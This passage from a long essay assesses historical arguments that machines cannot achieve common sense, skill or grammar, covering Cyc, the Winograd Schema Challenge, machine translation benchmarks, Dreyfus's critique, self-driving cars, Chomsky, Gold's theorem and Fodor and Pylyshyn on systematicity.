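Some researchers accepted Bar-Hillel's premise and set out to write the encyclopedia. Douglas Lenat began the largest such project, Cyc, in 1984. Over the following decades, its staff wrote millions of everyday facts and rules in a formal language. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, a journal article, describes Cyc's resources as huge and its results as rather unimpressive, and quotes a verdict that it was among the most controversial projects in the history of AI. The article adds that stored common sense is of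 little use without a mechanism for applying it to real problems.

Cyc's results fit Bar-Hillel's expectation that writing down enough everyday knowledge for general use would be hopeless. One project cannot prove that the task is impossible, though, and Cyc did show that people can formalise a great deal of this knowledge. Bar-Hillel was wrong about translation because machines turned out not to need the knowledge to be formalised.

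### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on sentences much like Bar-Hillel's. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the full version in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Each item has a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and changing one word changes which of them it refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair of sentences in 1972.

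The examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, and the score is the percentage of pronouns the program resolves correctly. Guessing scores 50%, and so does any trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the first thing mentioned. People score around 95%, and a program has to come close to 100% to pass. The designers rejected pairs that a program could solve by simple association. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills cannot be pregnant.

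Davis (2016) pointed out in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* that some languages force a translator to resolve the pronoun. In French, for example, a trophy is masculine and a suitcase feminine, so "it" in the trophy sentence becomes *il* when it refers to the trophy and *elle* when it refers to the suitcase.

Levesque and his co-authors thought a program would most likely pass their test by using knowledge that people had encoded by hand. They called the test "Google-proof" because access to a large body of English text would probably not help much. They also found it wildly implausible that the statistical properties of a single word could change who "they" refers to in Winograd's original example, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. But they did not insist on hand-encoded knowledge, and wrote "so be it" if statistical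 methods worked better.

At first the test seemed as hard as they expected. A 2016 contest began with 60 similar pronoun problems, taken mostly from published writing. The best of the six programs entered scored 58%. New York University's page on the challenge records that the organisers awarded no prizes and cancelled the second round. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the other entrants had programmed in the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones.

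Three years later, language models improved quickly on the test. On a standard set of 273 sentences, one model scored 72.5% in May 2019 and another scored 90.1% in November. Their developers had trained them on large amounts of text and then on sentences similar to those in the test.

Some of the sentences could be solved by word association alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees, so a program can use that association to choose the roof. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273, or 13.6%. These are too few to explain the final result. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%, and one that scored 90.1% overall must have got at least 88% of the other sentences right.

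Subtler problems may have mattered more. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues blamed lenient scoring, patterns that remained in the sentences, and training text that gave away the answers or the reasoning. Correcting for these problems significantly lowered the scores of the models they tested. The sentences had been on the web for years, and *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one widely used collection of training text contains 58.2% of them.

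Gevers and colleagues reworded the items in WinoGrande, a later test with 44,000 items of the same general type, so that the missing word came at the end. Every model they tested did worse on the reworded items. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, fell from 78% to 70%. Memorisation seemed to play little part, since scores differed only minimally between items that were probably in the models' training data and items that were not. The drop suggests that the original scores overstated what these models could do, though the rewording also changed the scoring. The researchers scored the original items by the probability a model gave to the words after the gap, and the reworded items by the probability it gave to the answer itself.

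Before the first contest, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the test would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the 2012 paper's three authors, Davis and Morgenstern, conceded that he had been right and that common sense remained a major unsolved problem. The systems they were writing about were much weaker than today's. Hofstadter's warning was also only partly accurate, because the programs that passed were general language models that needed only a little extra training for the task, not programs built around a trick for pronouns.

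The claim that the test was Google-proof turned out to be wrong. In 2012 the test's designers checked some of their sentences by counting the pages that Google returned for a phrase, a measure that Kocijan and colleagues now call much too simple because it ignores context. The designers were right that such counts could not solve the schemas, but they wrongly extended this conclusion to everything that a machine might learn from a large body of text.

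### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known comparison of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports on 60 systems. Professional annotators marked errors in translations of news, social media posts, speech, fiction and other texts for 15 language pairs. They also judged human translations by the same standard. The organisers then grouped the top translations whose scores were too close to separate.

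The human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs. In the other nine, annotators preferred at least one machine translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, led the other systems in 14 pairs. The organisers, whose report is subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, had deliberately chosen difficult documents. By this measure, machines have reached Bar-Hillel's standard, a qualified human translator, for many language pairs. The results do not show that machines translate better than the best human translators, because each human translation in the test represents only the work of the people hired for it.

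*North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes a widely used translation test from 2024 as mostly "solved" by the top systems and the 2026 WMT test as significantly more difficult. Cohere scored its translations with another company's language model because older automatic measures no longer agree well with human judgments. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also used a language model as judge, and ranked strong general-purpose models near the top and small open models near the bottom.

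Machine rankings deserve some caution. In 2025 a system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower. The FACET researchers suggest that their judge may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original, and lower scores to the freer choices of someone translating from scratch.

Bar-Hillel also made a more modest argument, which average scores do not refute. He accepted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific texts, perhaps absent from whole articles, but he thought a person would have to check the output as long as they sometimes occurred. In the specialised tests in 2025, systems were still weak on technical terms, unusual input and grammatical gender, which can depend on working out who or what a word refers to. A publisher of medical instructions may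 therefore still want a human editor, though it would probably also want a second person to check a human translator's work.

### What remains of the case for symbols

Defenders of symbolic AI can reply that the most capable current systems are not purely neural. AlphaGo combined its neural networks with a search through possible moves. The AI agents that formalised the classification of finite simple groups relied on Lean, a symbolic program in the strict sense, to check their proof. Language models also write and run computer code when a task requires exact calculation.

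Newell and Simon deserve some credit for predicting how such systems work. Their second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them until one passes a test. A model that drafts a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again fits this description well, and so does much of what models write in a chain of thought. Translation has moved in the same direction. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce a series of drafts for each passage. A model then compared the drafts in pairs, and the draft that won the most comparisons became the translation. In tests on the previous year's material, this worked clearly better than scoring each draft separately.

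This supports the view that symbols are useful, and perhaps that very capable systems will always use them somewhere. It gives less support to the claim that whatever does the thinking must itself be a symbol system. In the translation example, both the generator and the judge are neural networks. A mathematician's use of Lean also doesn't show that the mathematician's brain works like Lean.

A deeper version of the reply is that networks may have learned symbols of their own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They found that its internal activity encoded which squares were occupied and by which player. When they altered this activity to represent a different position, the network usually predicted moves legal in that position. The pattern for a square therefore meets part of Newell and Simon's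 definition, since the network's behavior depends on what the pattern stands for.

If researchers found such structure in every capable network, the claim that symbols are necessary might be true. But it would no longer be a reason to think that neural networks cannot be intelligent, because training would have produced the symbols without anyone writing them. Newell and Simon's definition also requires more than the Othello result showed. A symbol must be able to stand for any expression, and expressions must stay the same until a process changes them. Nobody has shown that the patterns inside large language models meet these conditions in general. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network that did not meet them could not reliably recombine what it had learned.

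## Dreyfus and the argument from skill, body and background understanding

Hubert Dreyfus argued against Newell and Simon's hypothesis more than ten years before they published it. Chess was only one case in his wider argument that human intelligence does not come from applying rules. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's research through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his pessimistic report.

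That report, from 1965, opens with four predictions that Simon made in 1957. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Dreyfus compared these predictions with the results so far. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. He saw early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition alike.

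Dreyfus explained the pattern by three things that people did and programs did not. People pick up cues at the edge of awareness without examining them one by one. They separate the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones. They also tolerate ambiguity, settling on a meaning precise enough for the situation without ruling out every alternative. Martin and Williams call this an argument by diagnosis. It offers the best explanation of why research had stalled, but does not prove that research would never recover.

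### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) traces AI researchers' confidence to four assumptions. The main text dates from 1972, and the 1992 edition adds a long introduction on neural networks.

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches. A nerve cell either fires or does not, which seems to support this, but if the rate of firing carries the information, the brain works more like an analogue device, in which quantities vary continuously. Dreyfus added that even a digital brain might be wired like a huge perceptron with random connections. A program could simulate such a network, but it would not contain the rules that symbolic AI researchers were looking for.

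The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information, however the brain's cells work. Dreyfus asked what rules someone would need to pick out a red square from a set of coloured shapes. One could tell the person to count the sides, and perhaps explain how to recognise a side by checking whether points lie on a straight line. But nobody looking at the shapes notices any such points, and it is unclear what instructions would distinguish red from blue. Dreyfus saw no independent evidence that people follow further instructions unconsciously once they run out of conscious ones.

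The epistemological assumption is the weaker claim that rules can describe any behaviour that isn't arbitrary, even if people don't follow those rules, and that a computer could use them to reproduce the behaviour. A formula might describe how a cyclist stays upright even though the cyclist never uses it. Dreyfus replied that people cope with cases that fall outside any rule. In a conversation about promising authors, someone might say "The idea is in the pen". A program with rules about which objects fit into which pens could only reject the sentence or guess, but a listener understands it despite finding it odd.

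The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour breaks down into separate facts that mean the same in every situation. John McCarthy, for example, treated being at home as a physical state of the world in his logical notation. Dreyfus objected that a person in the back garden is still at home, while a new owner who has not yet moved the furniture in can be in the house but not at home. Being at home depends on ownership, habits and purposes, and describing those requires describing further situations.

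### Skill without rules

Dreyfus took his alternative from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In Heidegger's example, a carpenter at work experiences a hammer as something for driving in nails, and notices its properties only when something goes wrong, such as when it proves too heavy. Dreyfus described walking into a familiar room in the same way. People ignore the dust unless they are janitors, and they ignore the windows unless the room is hot. They have crawled and walked around many rooms, which has given them a feeling for what matters, so they don't select these facts from a list. Even recognising a chair draws on having a body that gets tired and on living among people who make furniture.

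Knowledge of this kind is tacit, meaning that people know how to do something without being able to state the rules for it. Dreyfus admitted that for years he had no good answer to anyone who suspected that the rules were there but hidden. Stuart Dreyfus supplied one with an account of how people acquire skills. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers divided the process into five stages and used driving as an example:

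| Stage | How the driver decides |
|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a set speed |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses cues learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine |
| Competent | Chooses a goal and works out what matters for it, for example by considering speed and road surface on an exit ramp before deciding whether to brake |
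| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do about it |
| Expert | Feels it and slows down, without deliberating |

On Dreyfus's account, people rely on rules mainly when they begin learning a skill. He wrote that arguing that experts must still follow those rules unconsciously is like claiming that cyclists still use invisible training wheels.

The comparison shows only that the rules might disappear. Critics answered that the brothers had described only how expertise feels, and that some mechanism must produce it. Since nobody knew of a mechanism other than symbols and rules, the critics concluded that it must be those. The brothers at first suggested that the brain might match situations against stored holograms, an idea Dreyfus later called vague and implausible. Neural networks gave them a much better reply, because a network can learn to respond to situations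 without anyone writing rules that relate the features of those situations.

### Turing on rules of conduct

Turing had considered a related argument in 1950. The argument was that people would be no better than machines if they regulated their lives by a definite set of rules, but there are no such rules, so people are not machines. Turing accepted that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance. For example, a driver who knows to stop at red and go at green may meet a faulty signal that shows both.

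The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise implies only that people would be machines if they had such rules. They could still be machines without them. Turing also distinguished rules of conduct, which people can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to the body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A machine needs only laws of behaviour, and failing to find such laws does not establish that people lack them. For example, Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

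Dreyfus accepted that the body obeys physical laws but thought this gave AI no support. The researchers he was criticising wanted programs that reason about facts, and no one proposed to calculate human behaviour from the physics of the brain. He added that such a calculation might be physically impossible, citing Hans Bremermann's estimate that a gram of matter can process at most 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. But this limit does not rule out a crude simulation that ignores quantum effects. Following each of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ atoms through 10¹⁵ steps a second, at 10,000 bits a step, would take about 10⁴⁵ bits a second, which is far beyond any real computer but below Bremermann's limit for a single gram.

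The more serious weakness in Dreyfus's answer is that he considers only two kinds of program, those that apply logic to facts and those that solve equations for the brain's physics. A neural network is of neither kind, because its program consists of rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules of conduct that a person could follow or laws of chemistry. A computer can apply these rules exactly and still produce behaviour that nobody knows how to put into rules. Dreyfus had mentioned such programs when discussing the biological assumption, but he left them out of his reply to Turing.

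### Papert's rebuttal

Papert had made a similar complaint in 1968 in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objecting that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Even if those machines had failed for lack of capacity, Papert argued, a computer with a million times as much might succeed. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". He also rejected introspection as evidence about machines. He argued that experience is a poor guide even to how people work, since a clear blue sky looks smooth although the eye's light-sensitive cells are separate.

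Dreyfus argued on philosophical grounds that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play table tennis. Papert answered that this was a routine question for control engineers and that Heidegger had no bearing on it. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players of varying skill.

Papert correctly identified the scope premise in Dreyfus's argument, but he was too confident about symbolic AI. He denied that the field was stagnating and compared it to aviation, where engineers had stopped building whole aeroplanes and begun to specialise. Over the next twenty years, work on translation and common sense fitted Dreyfus's description better. The method that eventually succeeded grew out of the neural networks that Papert and Minsky criticised in *Perceptrons*, a year after Papert defended symbolic AI.

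### Rules, digital computers and human bodies

Dreyfus made three kinds of claim, and some have held up much better than others. He was most successful in arguing against explicit rules. He doubted that anyone could give a computer common sense by writing down facts and rules, and the long effort to do so by hand supported his view. In 1986 the Dreyfus brothers also predicted that Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to produce intelligent machines in ten years, would fail. The Japanese government closed it in 1992 and conceded that it had made little impact on the computer market. Symbolic programs have still done very well where people can state the rules and the goal precisely, as in chess and proof checking.

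Dreyfus's claims about digital computers have failed. In 1965 he thought that chess, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns would have to wait for a different kind of machine. In 1972 he concluded that, as far as biology is relevant, the evidence counts against producing intelligence with digital computers. But today's language models run on digital computers. His scope premise, that a digital computer must work by applying rules to facts about the world, was true of nearly all the AI programs he examined. By 1992 he had dropped the premise, and wrote that computers simulating neural networks "do not count as physical symbol systems".

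Third, Dreyfus claimed that a machine would need something like a human body and human concerns. This claim isn't about any particular technology, so it could in principle outlast all of them. Dreyfus illustrated it with two sentences from Lenat, the founder of Cyc: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Working out what Mary wanted seems to depend on imagining her feelings rather than consulting facts about dogs and windows.

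A television programme that set Dreyfus against Lenat included Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as evidence for Lenat's side. Madeleine had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books that people read aloud to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, feelings and long experience of dealing with people. This was a fair answer, because her case cannot show how much of her common sense came from the books and how much from having a body.

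Many language models have learned from text alone and have none of the things on Dreyfus's list, yet they resolve most sentences of this type correctly. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that people with bodies wrote the text, so a model uses the results of their experience. That is probably true, but it concedes that a machine can use those results without having a body itself.

### What Dreyfus expected of neural networks in 1992

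Dreyfus was more open-minded in the 1992 introduction than its title suggests. He wrote that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, and accepted that engineers could in principle duplicate the mechanisms of the brain. He welcomed neural networks as evidence that skilled behaviour need not rest on a theory of the subject. He also praised a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and called this method, reinforcement learning, "a small step in the right direction".

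But he expected little more. Connectionism, as people called neural network research, was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail", and he thought substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. He gave specific reasons:

| Obstacle in 1992 | Later systems |
|---|---|
| The person who chooses the training examples supplies the intelligence | Language models first learn to predict ordinary text, without a teacher who marks the right answers. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games |
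| A feature may matter only in combination with others, and keeping statistics on every combination is impractical | Training adjusts a fixed number of weights and keeps no separate record for each combination |
| Reinforcement learning needs a rule for rewards, and everyday human life supplies no such rule | Developers train a network to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as rewards |
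| A network may need the brain's size, architecture and initial wiring to generalise as people do | Transformers have a different architecture. The largest open language models of 2025 had about a trillion weights, against the hundreds of trillions of connections that Dreyfus attributed to the brain |

The first three obstacles were real features of the methods he described, and researchers got around each one without copying a person. The last row is less conclusive. Language models generalise well enough to do much of what people do with text, but their errors can be very unlike human ones.

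Dreyfus illustrated such errors with a story about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks in a forest. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows and failed on new photographs. The story may be a legend, since the writer Gwern Branwen searched for the original experiment and found only retellings, but networks do make this kind of error. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals, and that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from.

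Another of his objections still has some force. He wrote that a trained network cannot detect when the world has changed so much that its training no longer applies, as happened to economic forecasts in the 1973 oil crisis. A language model can now use new information it is given, and can sometimes detect that its knowledge is out of date. But its weights usually stay fixed after training, so lasting changes still depend on its developers.

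These obstacles led Dreyfus to a dilemma. Symbolic AI would have to spell out everything that people understand simply by being human, which he thought hopeless. A learning machine could avoid that task, but it would have to share enough of our concerns and structure to generalise as we do. He thought it "at least as unlikely" that anyone could build a device enough like us to act and learn in our world.

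### Driving as a test

Driving is a good test of this pessimism, because a driver has to act in the physical world, in real time and among other people. The Dreyfus brothers used driving as a model of human skill, and early attempts to automate it went badly. In the early 1980s the US Defense Department began funding work towards three ten-year goals for AI, including a truck that could plot its own course and steer itself. According to Dreyfus, none of the goals looked close after five years and $500 million.

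In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that computers would find hard to take over. Levy and Murnane thought the driver had to take in so much at once that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules. This was a reasonable observation about writing rules, but it was a reason to doubt that computers would drive only if someone had to discover the rules first. Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads by 2010. Its sister company Waymo now combines neural networks trained on recorded and simulated driving with detailed maps and conventional software.

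Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, and in its own published analyses the company reports far fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The cars routinely turn across traffic. They have no fear of injury and do not get tired, so driving well in ordinary city traffic requires neither a human body nor human needs. But the cars have sensors and wheels and learn from what happens on roads, so they do not show that a machine can manage without any body. Their purposes are also simpler than most human ones, because the company specifies what counts as a good trip.

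Driverless cars also make mistakes that look much like the ones Dreyfus expected. Some have driven into construction zones or got in the way of emergency crews, and Waymo has recalled its software several times to correct faults. When highway patrol cars hold back traffic ahead of a closed road, a human driver normally sees at once that the officers are stopping everyone on purpose, and waits. The meaning of a slow or stationary patrol car depends on the situation, and software that treats it as an ordinary obstacle may try to drive around it.

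Errors like these are a good reason to restrict a service until the company fixes them. They are weak evidence for a permanent limit, because people also drive into closed roads and Waymo can train its software on such cases. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor measure of performance in rare situations. Dreyfus's account of skill is still useful because it suggests that such failures may occur where the right response depends on understanding what other people are trying to do.

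### Whether deep learning vindicated Dreyfus

Some writers regard the success of deep learning as a victory for Dreyfus. Components' online essay *Building Heideggerian AI* credits him with helping to build deep learning's philosophical foundations and argues that working neural networks have falsified rationalism, the view that intelligence rests on explicit reasoning about an independent world. The historical claim is doubtful, since Dreyfus himself wrote that neural network research was inspired by the study of the brain and not by philosophy.

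Dreyfus's philosophical claim also goes too far. Neural networks show that a machine can master a subject without people writing down a theory of it, but not that the trained machine has no theory. Dreyfus relied on studies of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, in which researchers found no consistent higher-level features across differently initialised versions. Later work suggests that networks sometimes do form internal models of their subject. One study, for example, found a representation of the board inside an Othello network.

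Others treat his critique as largely obsolete. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, notes that neural networks outperform people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation in 1965, all but problem solving. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 have since removed much of that exception. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, placed Dreyfus in a recurring pattern of dramatic success, philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty, with a third round beginning around 2018. The criticism came, but progress became much faster over the next eight years instead of stalling again.

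In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid conclude that systems combining learning with symbolic methods have come closer to disproving Dreyfus but have not done so. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car that hits a pole to avoid a person only appears to reason ethically, because its designers have programmed the choice. This is a fair objection to a hand-written rule, but it does not apply to behaviour that a system learns from examples. Schuering and Schmid also argue that such systems predict what to do without knowing what they are doing. No driving record or test score could answer that objection, so it concerns what understanding is and does not settle what machines can do.

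Dreyfus identified why symbolic AI would struggle with common sense and skill while many specialists expected quick success. A commenter in *AI prediction case study 2*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, undervalues this diagnosis by calling him a "baseline predictor", someone who always gives the same answer and from whom there is therefore little to learn. But the 1992 introduction supports part of the complaint, because Dreyfus recognised that neural networks avoided his main objection to symbolic AI and still forecast little progress.

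Martin and Williams come closest to explaining what Dreyfus missed. They point out that language models, like Deep Blue with its stored games, draw on records of skilled behaviour, which a machine can use even if the people who produced them could never explain what they did. So knowledge can be tacit and still be available to machines. They describe the result as a partnership that still depends on human intelligence. That description fits language models better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned a skill its designers could not state in rules and did so without any record of human play.

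## Arguments that a statistical learner cannot acquire grammar or recombine what it has learned

Language models learn from finite records of what people have written, yet a speaker of English can produce and understand sentences that nobody has used before. Three arguments published between 1957 and 1988 seemed to show that a learner using statistics alone could not acquire a grammar from such records, or the ability to recombine words freely.

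### Two sentences that had never occurred

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise at once that only the first is grammatical. They read it with the intonation of a normal sentence and remember it more easily, whereas they read the reversal as a list of unrelated words. The argument runs as follows:

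1. Neither string, nor any part of either, has ever occurred in English.
2. A statistical model judges a string by how closely it matches what has occurred.
3. So any statistical model must treat the two strings alike, as "equally 'remote' from English".
4. Speakers do not treat them alike, so their knowledge of grammar is not statistical.

Line 2 fairly described the statistical models of the time. Chomsky was arguing against models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, as he had specified a year earlier in *Three Models for the Description of Language*. The obvious way to build such a model is to count how often each sequence of words occurs in a large body of text, but there is too little data for this to work. The computer scientist Peter Norvig points out in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model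 that predicts each word from the previous two needs a quadrillion probabilities. Almost all the counts will be zero, whether or not the sequence is grammatical.

In *Formal grammar and information theory*, Pereira (2000) identified the unstated assumption in Chomsky's argument that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had devised a way to set aside some probability for unseen events, which Good published in 1953. This alone does not answer Chomsky, because a model could still give both strings the same small probability. To tell them apart, the model has to apply what it has learned about one word to similar words. "Green" may never have come before "ideas", but it often comes before words that behave like "ideas".

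Pereira's model does this with 16 hidden classes of words. The probability that word y follows word x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c)

where the sum runs over the 16 classes c. Nobody tells the model which words are nouns or adjectives. Training finds whatever classes best predict the text. For 100,000 words, the model needs about 3 million probabilities, against 10 billion for a table of all pairs. After training on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversal. If the two opening words are equally common, each of the four steps from one word to the next is on average about 21 times as probable in the grammatical order.

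So the conclusion fails even for a very simple model with no neural network. The argument also assumed that a statistical model can only count sequences. In a footnote, Chomsky allowed that a richer relation between statistics and grammar was not unthinkable, but wrote that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws. One of his examples was a string that begins "the man who" and ends "are here", with a verb phrase of any length in between. The beginning and the end could each appear in a grammatical sentence, but "man" needs "is". Pereira's model looks back only one word, so it cannot detect the error, and any model with a fixed window will miss it if the gap is long enough.

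Networks that carry information forward through a whole sentence do much better. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested whether such networks, trained only to predict words, could predict whether a verb should be singular or plural when many words separated it from its subject. The tests included nonsense sentences such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where meaning gives no help. The networks predicted reliably in four languages, and in Italian they were not far behind people.

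Chomsky was right that being probable is not the same as being grammatical, since a grammatical sentence full of rare words may be less probable than a garbled one made of common words. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) offers a more charitable reading of the 1957 passage, based on Chomsky's later criticism of the philosopher W. V. Quine. On this reading, a probability model can describe grammatical contrasts only if it comes with a theory of how learners generalise from examples. Pereira's hidden classes are a small theory of that kind.

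### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked what any learner could infer from example sentences alone. In his setting, a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless list that contains every sentence of the language at least once and nothing else. After each sentence, it names a grammar. It identifies the language if, from some point on, it names the same correct grammar every time. To identify a class of languages, it must succeed for every language in the class and every possible list of that language's sentences.

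Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Take the infinite language a, aa, aaa and so on, and suppose that a learner can identify every finite language. An adversary then builds a list:

1. Repeat "a" until the learner names the language that contains only "a". This must happen eventually, since an endless list of "a" is a proper list for that language.
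2. Repeat "aa" until the learner names the language that contains only "a" and "aa". This must happen for the same reason.
3. Continue with "aaa", then "aaaa", and so on forever.

The learner should settle on the infinite language, because the whole list contains every string in it, but it changes its answer infinitely often. A learner that instead guesses the infinite language after a few examples and never changes its answer fails when those examples come from a finite language.

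Even the simplest standard families of grammars include all the finite languages and some infinite ones. Adults seldom tell children which strings are ungrammatical, so a child seems to have the same kind of evidence as Gold's learner and yet succeeds. The philosopher Kent Johnson (2004) explains that many cognitive scientists saw the theorem as the precise form of an argument for innate grammar. In this argument, if the examples don't stop a child from guessing too large a language, something else must, and that constraint would seem to be unlearned and specific to language.

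The theorem applies to all learners, whether children or machines, symbolic or statistical. It shows that a successful learner must favour some languages over others before it hears any sentences. Pereira argues that this preference need not be specific to language, since general limits on the complexity of a learner's hypotheses can also make generalisation possible.

The result also depends on Gold's strict conditions. The survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* notes that the model assumes nothing about the order of the examples or how often each one appears.

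| Gold's condition | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|
| The learner sees only correct sentences | If someone also labels incorrect strings, a learner can identify a very wide class of languages, as Gold himself proved |
| The sentences may come in any order, and their frequencies mean nothing | If they come at random with fixed probabilities, the absence of a sentence becomes evidence |
| The final grammar must be exactly right | If small errors are allowed and examples are random, a limited number of examples is enough for some infinite classes |

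Suppose that speakers of the infinite language say "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, and so on. The chance of hearing "a" twenty times in a row is then about one in a million, so the adversary's list is very unlikely to occur by accident. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) shows that for a very broad class of random sources, including probabilistic grammars, one algorithm will with probability 1 eventually find the exact probabilities and keep them.

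The algorithm searches through possible programs, so it is impractical. Pereira adds that fitting models with hidden variables is computationally intractable in most cases, although researchers have made good progress with carefully chosen models. These results remove Gold's theorem as a reason to think that learning from examples is impossible, but they don't establish how many sentences a real learner needs.

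### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn considered what a learner can do with the words it already knows. They observed that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might have such a gap, because they could have learned one page without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the absence of such gaps systematicity, and held that thought has it too. Even an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

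Symbolic systems easily explain why someone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the first thought consists of separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, the same symbols and rules also produce the second. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, one unit might stand for the whole thought, and having that unit gives no reason to expect another for the reverse. Such a network could similarly infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q".

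Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that someone could build a network without gaps, but argued that its designer would have to explain why the gaps never appear. The only known explanation, they said, was that the network implements a symbolic system. Networks would then be a theory of the brain's hardware, not of thinking. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) stresses that they set no limit on what a network could implement. Their argument limits machines only if one also assumes that a network's internal states have no parts.

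Paul Smolensky had already described a way to give them parts. His method, the tensor product, appears in Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, from 1987. Each person and each role gets a pattern of numbers. Let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Multiply each number for a person by each number for that person's role, then add the results for the two people. This sets the activity of four units:

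| Thought | Lover's contribution | Loved one's contribution | Activity of the four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| The girl loves John | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The lover's two numbers are half the sum of the first two activities and half the sum of the last two. The first row gives (1, 2), which is John, and the second gives (3, 1), which is the girl. No single unit stands for John, but the network can still recover him from the whole pattern, and the same units can represent either thought.

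In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the parts of such a pattern are not separately present, so they cannot cause anything, and that a network need not use this code. Their second objection is sound, but it also applies to symbolic programs, since a programmer can easily write a rule that accepts "John" only before the verb. In either kind of machine, systematicity comes from general rules, and the practical question is whether training produces them.

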